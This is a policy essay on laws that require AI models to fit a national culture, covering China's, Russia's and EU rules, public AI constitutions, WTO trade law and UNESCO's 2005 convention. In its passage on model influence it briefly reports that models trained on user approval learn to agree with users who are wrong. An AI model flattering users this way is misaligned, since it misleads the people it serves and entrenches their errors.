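These laws require different things from a developer, though all are described as rules about values or culture. A good way to tell the duties apart is to ask whether a model could comply by refusing to answer.

| Duty | What an examiner checks | Can a refusal comply? | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid forbidden content | Whether an answer contains anything on a list | Usually | China's list of 31 risks |
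| Promote named values | Whether answers express the values | No | China's draft of April 2023 |
| Serve a language or group adequately | Whether answers are correct and useful to the people concerned | No, unless refusing is the right response | The EU's data rule, for high-risk systems only |

Suppose a woman in Kashgar, in western China, asks a chatbot in Uyghur how to recover unpaid wages. The chatbot could avoid forbidden content by refusing to answer, or promote values by praising hard work and social harmony in perfect Uyghur. But to serve her adequately, it has to explain accurately, in language she understands, where she can file a claim and what evidence she needs.

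A duty to avoid certain content is the easiest to enforce, because an examiner needs only a list and some test questions. A duty to promote values is harder, because someone must judge how patriotic or harmonious an answer is. Russia's planned status checks face this difficulty. An examiner testing whether a model serves a group needs competent speakers, correct answers and preferably users who can say whether the advice helped.

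In practice, a duty to avoid some content can become a duty to produce other content. China's final rules mostly require companies to avoid certain content and only encourage positive content, but the tests also limit how often a model may refuse ordinary questions about China's political system and history. A developer whose model has to answer such questions without harming the nation's image will find the official account the safest choice. This may be one reason Qwen and DeepSeek so often give that account, although Waight and colleagues' findings on training data offer another.

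A strict duty to avoid certain content also does not ensure that a model serves a minority. Under the 2025 standard's reference methods, a company's question banks must cover every language its service supports. This is sensible because safeguards can be weaker in less common languages, but it means that a company supporting Uyghur needs additional test questions and people who can judge the answers. If few customers use Uyghur, the company can avoid that expense by not supporting it.

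## Should the law require cultural alignment?

A law that leads companies to stop supporting Uyghur does nothing for the people who speak it. Another kind of duty might do better, but the case for any such duty depends on an argument that governments seldom set out in full. It has five premises:

1. Widely used AI models carry the values of a particular culture and influence the people who use them.
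2. A political community may protect its own culture.
3. The state can say what that culture is.
4. Regulators can specify what counts as fitting that culture, and test whether a model does.
5. A legal duty achieves this better than guidelines or the market.

This arrangement is the author's own. Politicians usually state only one or two of the premises. Putin, for example, argued directly from the influence of "alien values" to the need for Russia to control how its models behave.

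The conclusion requires all five. Somebody who gave each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would have to give the whole set a chance of

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The premises aren't really independent, and there may be other grounds for a duty, but one doubtful premise is enough to greatly weaken the case.

### Do models influence their users?

There is fairly strong evidence that models lean towards American and other Western answers, but weaker evidence that this changes what people think. Studies such as Jeripity Venkata's compared models' advice with survey answers and did not follow users to see whether their views changed. A chatbot instructed to persuade people can change their opinions, but nobody has given that instruction to the chatbot when a woman in Lagos asks it how much of her salary her father can expect, and she may ignore the answer, as many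 people ignore advice columns.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, describe how a model might influence people unintentionally. Repetition can make a false statement feel truer, so a user's misconception may harden when a model echoes it. Models trained on people's approval also learn to agree with users who are wrong. This tendency complicates the premise that models Americanise local opinion, because a model that agrees with its users will often repeat their own culture's views to them, and may entrench those views more than it changes them.

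AI systems can also affect people without changing their minds. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, points out that AI systems already rank speech, filter applicants and sort claims. Khan and colleagues found that models' ratings of individualist and collectivist job application letters changed with details of the prompt. If an employer's system favours self-promotion, a modest applicant could lose an interview without ever reading the model's output.

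The premise is therefore strongest for systems that help decide what happens to people and weakest for private conversations. China's and Russia's rules on values mainly concern models that talk to the public, where the evidence of influence is weaker.

### What a community may protect

International law gives some support to a community's claim to protect its culture. The 1966 covenant on economic, social and cultural rights recognises a right to take part in cultural life. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) also points to treaties on collective cultural rights, such as the African Charter of 1981 and a European convention on national minorities of 1995. These rights often protect people from the majority in their own state. If a government cites them to require that chatbots reflect the national culture, its minorities can cite them too, as Māori might.

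Norms that harm people are a harder problem. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, argue that developers should start from universal human rights. They worry mainly about "value imposition", in which the values of the place where a system is built shape its behaviour everywhere else, and the people affected have little chance to object. They consider human rights necessary but not sufficient. On this view, rights are a minimum that no local norm may violate, and communities can add their own values to them.

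A cultural relativist would reply that right and wrong depend on culture, so a violation in one society may be proper in another. Prabhakaran and colleagues answer with the political scientist Jack Donnelly's idea of "relative universality". On this view, human rights are a minimal response to threats that modern institutions pose almost everywhere, but societies can apply them differently. There is also evidence that African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions support these rights.

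Relativism is a poor basis for a legal duty. If each culture is right by its own standards, so is a minority culture, and the majority has no special reason to impose its norms on everyone in the country.

The charge of neo-imperialism is more serious. Western governments have used human rights selectively for their own political ends, as Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge. But people have also invoked these rights against colonial rule and against their own authoritarian governments, and few people facing censorship or torture reject the right to be free from it as foreign. The committee that drafted the Universal Declaration included representatives from China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union.

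Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind and one of the paper's authors, had argued earlier that developers should look for fair ways to choose values rather than try to identify a single true morality. One possibility is an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. A devout Muslim, a Confucian and an atheist might all want a chatbot to treat parents with respect, and developers would not have to settle which of them is right about the foundations of ethics.

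A fair process can still produce an unfair rule. If most participants think landlords should be allowed to turn away tenants of a certain faith, careful discussion may not change their minds. A fair process therefore works best for choosing among options that respect everyone's rights, after the floor of basic rights has excluded the rest.

### Aspirations and existing values

Kazeev and Phan would ask what people aspire to instead of what they prefer. People say they want an accurate assistant, for example, but reward one that flatters them. The proposed floor has models aim for competence, but only within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, models may adapt to local culture in their language, their manners and their advice on matters where reasonable people differ, such as how to weigh family against independence. Kazeev and Phan call it "incompetent,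 not principled" to give a collectivist user career advice that assumes an individualist outlook.

They support the need for a floor with figures on violence against children and bribery. UNICEF estimated that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and about 30 percent of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of survey respondents said that accepting a bribe on duty was never justifiable. Rich countries have problems too, since 68 percent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services.

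Not all of these figures measure values. A European who says connections are the easiest route may be complaining about it. In another of their examples, about nine in ten respondents in four Arab countries said people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections, and they may have been complaining too. A model could use this fact to describe the local job market more accurately without endorsing the practice.

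The contrast between aspirations and flaws also fails in some of the cases that matter most. Parents who tell a pollster that a child needs physical punishment are expressing an aspiration, because they are saying how they think people ought to raise children. They don't see this view as a flaw, so anyone who calls it one needs a reason that doesn't come from the parents' own answers.

Kazeev and Phan recognise that critics may see their floor as a Western product of the Enlightenment. They reply that its parts can be judged by standards other than popularity, since accuracy depends on the facts and competence on results. This defends accuracy well but does less for people's rights, because an accurate, honest and competent model could write the landlord's letter wherever the law permits it. By their own count, physical punishment of children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions.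 Accuracy would require a model to describe the harm to children, but a parent who accepted that harm would not have violated any part of the floor.

Minimum standards of accuracy and honesty are therefore useful but incomplete, and a law on cultural fit would also need minimum human-rights standards. Under such a law, a community could ask that models take account of its customs, but not that they help one group of citizens exclude another or tell parents that beating a child is harmless.

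### Official lists and public constitutions

Russia's president approved the country's list of traditional values, and China's Communist Party adopted its list of socialist values. An official list has the advantages of being short, public and the same for every company. But officials have an interest in what it contains, and they can define the national culture to include respect for the government.

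A list also fixes values at one point in time, but Tzeng and Dignum note that values change with social and environmental conditions, so a model with a fixed target can go out of date. Surveys can track such changes and are harder for a minister to distort, but they only record what people say when asked. Respondents have no opportunity to hear the other side or to decide which of their customs they want a machine to repeat.

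*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes keeping Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, but having the public write them. Abiri objects to a private company writing the principles for everybody. Each country would adopt its own AI constitution, and developers of the most powerful models would have to use it in training, or have strong incentives to do so, if they wanted to operate there.

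The drafting would start with a public education campaign, because few people know enough about AI to take part. Hearings and online consultations would then collect proposals. A small group of experts, politicians and representatives would write the text largely in private, where they could bargain. Finally, the draft would go back to the public for debate and ratification, perhaps by referendum. Constitutional scholars compare this process to an hourglass because participation is broad at the start and end and narrow in the middle.

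Abiri also proposes an AI court. Suppose a lending system refuses qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. The court would decide whether this broke the constitution, and its ruling would join a public collection of precedents. Developers could not afford to retrain a model after each case, so a ruling would mainly affect later models. Independent auditors would check compliance, and the state could protect compliant companies from some lawsuits or fine those that failed to comply.

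The purpose is legitimacy, which Abiri distinguishes from alignment. Power is legitimate in this sense when the people subject to it widely believe that its holder exercises it rightfully. Social media let far more people publish, yet many of them asked why a few companies should set the rules for public speech. A model could likewise give a country excellent advice and still lack legitimacy there.

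Abiri suggests three principles for regulation. Integration means making the rules in institutions that people already recognise, familiarity means explaining them in forms that people know, and contestation means giving people an impartial review that can correct both a decision and the rule behind it. A school ministry could apply these principles to a homework chatbot without having to define the national culture. Parliament could debate the chatbot's guidelines, the ministry could publish the reasons for them in ordinary language, and parents could appeal to an independent panel.

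Several things could go wrong with a public constitution:

- **It may not work.** Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment and assumes that training on written principles does what developers claim. The modest effect of training on the Swiss charter gives some reason for doubt.
- **It may be bland or unjust.** Drafters who keep only what everybody accepts will leave out what is distinctive, and a majority may ratify its own prejudices.
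- **Free speech law may forbid it.** An American company could argue that the state was compelling it to speak, like the schoolchildren whom the Supreme Court freed from a compulsory flag salute in 1943. Others could answer that the state may act to enrich public debate, as the court accepted when it upheld fairness rules for broadcasters.
- **Small states may be unable to enforce it.** A large developer might leave the market before training a model for a few million people.

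A more basic difficulty is that the process assumes people can publicly disagree with their government. Where they can't, a consultation on national values makes an official list look as though the public agreed to it. Wa Nkongolo describes regulation as a "value translation layer" that turns democratic principles into requirements. The metaphor is apt, but the requirements can be no more democratic than the principles they come from.

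Public deliberation can preserve part of the premise if people decide how an AI system should behave instead of what their culture is. They can vote on how they want a public chatbot to handle questions about marriage, and they can change their minds later. Voting can't settle what Vietnamese culture is, because a vote does not make a belief about it true.

### What a regulator can test

The premise that regulators can test cultural fit is the weakest of the five when applied to values. Test scores change with the format of the questions, and a good average score is weak evidence of how a model treats any particular person.

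Zhang and colleagues found that training towards such a score can also reduce the range of opinions in a model's answers. The model's usual answer may not be the majority's. On a question about how often people attend religious services, one trained model usually gave an answer that only 6 percent of people had chosen.

Even a perfect measuring instrument would not settle which answer expresses a given value. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a factory that pollutes a region but also provides jobs. Both its defenders and its opponents appeal to the good of the community, so an inspector testing whether a chatbot puts the community first could not mark an answer wrong for supporting or opposing the factory.

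Under a vague legal duty of cultural alignment, developers would naturally choose whatever is least likely to annoy the regulator, because they have to build a model in advance for millions of conversations. A defender of the duty might point out that courts often apply vague standards, such as what a reasonable driver would have done, and that the law is better for not listing every case. But a judge applies that standard to one accident, after hearing both sides, and publishes reasons.

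The premise is much stronger for language and local knowledge. Kazeev and Phan give the example of a user who asks whether a contract is enforceable without naming a country. A model that assumes American law gives a wrong answer in Nairobi, and a Kenyan lawyer can identify the error. Speakers of Luo can judge whether they understand a reply. A tester can check whether someone who followed a chatbot's instructions was able to register a birth. Such tests have errors too, but people can use evidence to argue about them.

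### Guidelines, markets and subsidies

There is a good case that guidelines and markets leave some people without a usable service. Only one of the 148 AI-related bills passed in 128 countries from 2016 to 2023 had culture as its main subject, according to a UNESCO report cited by the Indian news site ThePrint. The count ends before the Russian and Vietnamese laws and would miss rules on culture inside broader bills, but it suggests that legislators had seldom treated the matter as urgent.

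Canadian television offers a useful comparison. *Comments from the Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (CDCE, 2026), from an alliance of Canadian cultural organisations, quotes an official review of broadcasting. An hour of American drama costs three to four million dollars to make, but a Canadian channel can buy the rights for a few hundred thousand. An hour of English-language Canadian drama costs one to three million to make, more than its advertising is likely to recover, so nobody would make it without public support.

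AI has similar economics. A developer has already paid for its general model and can offer it in Kenya for little extra, while good Luo data cost money and bring in few customers. The comparison supports public action, but not necessarily a duty on companies. Canada supports drama with money and broadcasting rules, but does not require foreign scriptwriters to express Canadian values. Public datasets and grants might serve Luo speakers better than a law backed by fines.

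A legal duty is most useful where people can't choose another product. If a tax office replaces its staff with a chatbot, a taxpayer who doesn't understand it can't switch to another tax office, and a guideline gives them no legal claim.

### Protection or protectionism?

A duty to fit the local culture can also be a convenient way to keep out foreign competitors. Center for Data Innovation's *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker* (2025) makes this charge against the United Kingdom, which planned to give AI services better access to government-led projects if they were located in the country and "strategically aligned with our national goals". A government may have good reasons to keep hospital data on machines it can inspect, so the think tank is too quick to conclude that the security and industrial policy arguments both amount to protectionism. But "national goals" is a vague phrase and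 "national culture" is even vaguer, so either could be used to justify protectionism.

The intent behind a policy may not matter much. Aaronson (2024), in *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects*, observes that some countries' AI policies discriminate with or without direct intent. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, adds that nationalist policies appear to help countries that already have the largest and best-established technology firms. If so, a small country that cites culture to protect a local industry may lose good foreign services without making that industry competitive.

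Trade law, though not written for chatbots, offers a way to distinguish cultural protection from protectionism. In an article for a Harvard law journal, Liu predicted that AI rules based on local values and public morals would cause friction that the drafters of many trade agreements had not foreseen. The outcome of a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) would depend on a series of questions.

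Lawyers first have to decide whether generative AI is a good or a service. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* argues that treating it generally as a good is untenable, and analyses it under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Under that agreement, a country that has opened a sector without reservations must treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than its own. Applying the same rules to both can still breach this obligation if it gives local firms a competitive advantage, as a test of cultural values easily might. The obligation largely does not cover what a government buys for its own use.

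The country could then defend its rule under Article XIV, which allows measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. States have considerable freedom to decide what their public morals are, but less in how they protect them, because the measure must be necessary and must not be a disguised restriction on trade.

A WTO dispute over China's import rules shows the difference. China allowed only certain state-owned companies to import books and films, and defended this as a way of checking their content. In 2009 the WTO's judges accepted that China could check the content, but not that it needed to restrict who imported the goods, since the government could do the checking itself. Outside government purchasing, the same reasoning would make it hard for Russia to defend its ownership rule on moral grounds, because the rule excludes foreign models whatever values they express.

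### The cultural exemption and the 2005 convention

Some governments have tried to keep culture out of trade law. In the negotiations that created the WTO, the European Communities and Canada sought a general exemption for cultural products and services but did not get one. Canada has pursued the same aim in its own trade agreements since 1988.

Canada's exemption in the agreement with the United States and Mexico covers books, magazines, film, music and broadcasting. CDCE hopes that tribunals will read this definition as covering newer forms of culture, and warns that without an exemption, foreign digital services could call Canadian content rules discriminatory. A tribunal might accept that a system which generates songs belongs to the music industry, but it would have to read the definition much more broadly to cover a chatbot's advice on marriage. If Canada uses the exemption, the other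 countries may retaliate with measures of equivalent commercial effect.

The broadest legal support for cultural policy comes from UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005), which binds 157 states and the European Union. Article 5 affirms their sovereign right to protect and promote the diversity of cultural expressions on their territory. Article 20 requires them to consider the convention when interpreting other treaties, but the convention does not override those treaties. The United States has not joined.

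The convention is a weaker basis for cultural alignment than its title suggests, because it protects expressions, such as novels, films and songs, and the people who create them. A rule requiring a chatbot to recommend Vietnamese films would fit the convention well, but a rule requiring the chatbot to endorse Vietnamese family values would not, because an opinion on when a couple should move in together is not really a cultural work. The convention also says that nobody may invoke it to infringe human rights.

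States are now discussing how to apply the convention to AI. IFCCD's *Analytical Elements Related to a Survey on Legal Options* (2025), from an international federation of cultural organisations, lists seven options. Four are not binding (new guidelines, a declaration, an action plan or a recommendation), and three would bind states (an amendment, an agreed interpretation or an additional protocol). The federation favours a protocol, as did a group of 18 experts in December 2024. According to CDCE (2026), support for a protocol was near-unanimous at a meeting of the convention's committee in February 2026, though the parties still had to adopt it formally.

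The proposed protocol would cover generative AI, linguistic diversity, the transparency of platforms and how easily people can find local works. IFCCD also wants developers to ask creators for permission, pay them and disclose their training data. These are reasonable concerns for artists who fear for their income, but they have little to do with the values in a model's answers. A developer could pay every Canadian novelist for training data and still produce a model whose answers reflect American values rather than Canadian ones.

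### Which duty survives?

A duty to promote named values is the worst kind of requirement. It depends on an official account of the culture and on an examiner's idea of what expresses it, and it can require a model to say things that are false. Kazeev and Phan distinguish this from a duty to leave something out. European law already gives people a right to have some search results about them removed, and a company can comply honestly by omitting as little as possible and telling users that it has omitted something. When a law requires a model to assert a falsehood, no such compromise exists, and the developer has to obey or leave the market.

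A legal duty to avoid certain content can be acceptable if it is narrow. Germany's ban on Holocaust denial reflects the country's own history and concerns a well-documented fact, and independent courts decide what violates it. A chatbot can follow it without misleading anyone. A ban on harming the nation's image is different because it can forbid true statements. Forbidding content is therefore less of a problem than doing so through a law that is unclear, violates rights or stops people from learning what happened.

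Of the possible legal requirements, a duty to serve a language or group adequately withstands objections best. A law can require a hospital's AI system to be intelligible to patients who speak Hmong without defining a nation's values. Speakers of the language can help write the tests, and a foreign company can pass them on the same terms as a local one. The duty also supports people's rights instead of competing with them, since a patient who misunderstands a consent form has not really consented.

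Governments would need to plan for the cost of a legal requirement, which could lead companies to drop less profitable languages. Suppose that supporting Luo brings a company $300,000 a year in revenue and costs $200,000. If a new testing duty adds $150,000 a year, the company loses $50,000 a year on the language and may drop it. A state could avoid this by paying for shared test questions and by applying the duty first to public services, healthcare, schools and hiring, where mistakes do the most harm and people have the least choice. For ordinary chatbots, it could require companies only to publish how well the chatbots perform in each language they advertise.

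Some governments will find this too modest. They could argue that cultures change slowly, and that by the time anyone proves a foreign model has weakened respect for parents, a generation will have grown up with it. This worry has some merit, and it justifies studying the effects now and funding local alternatives. But governments still shouldn't prescribe the models' answers, because an official version of the culture could do the same slow damage and would be harder to escape.

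Under a duty of service, the woman in Hanoi who asks about moving in with her boyfriend would get an answer in good Vietnamese that states the law correctly and recognises why her grandmother might object. The duty would not specify whether the chatbot should take her grandmother's side.
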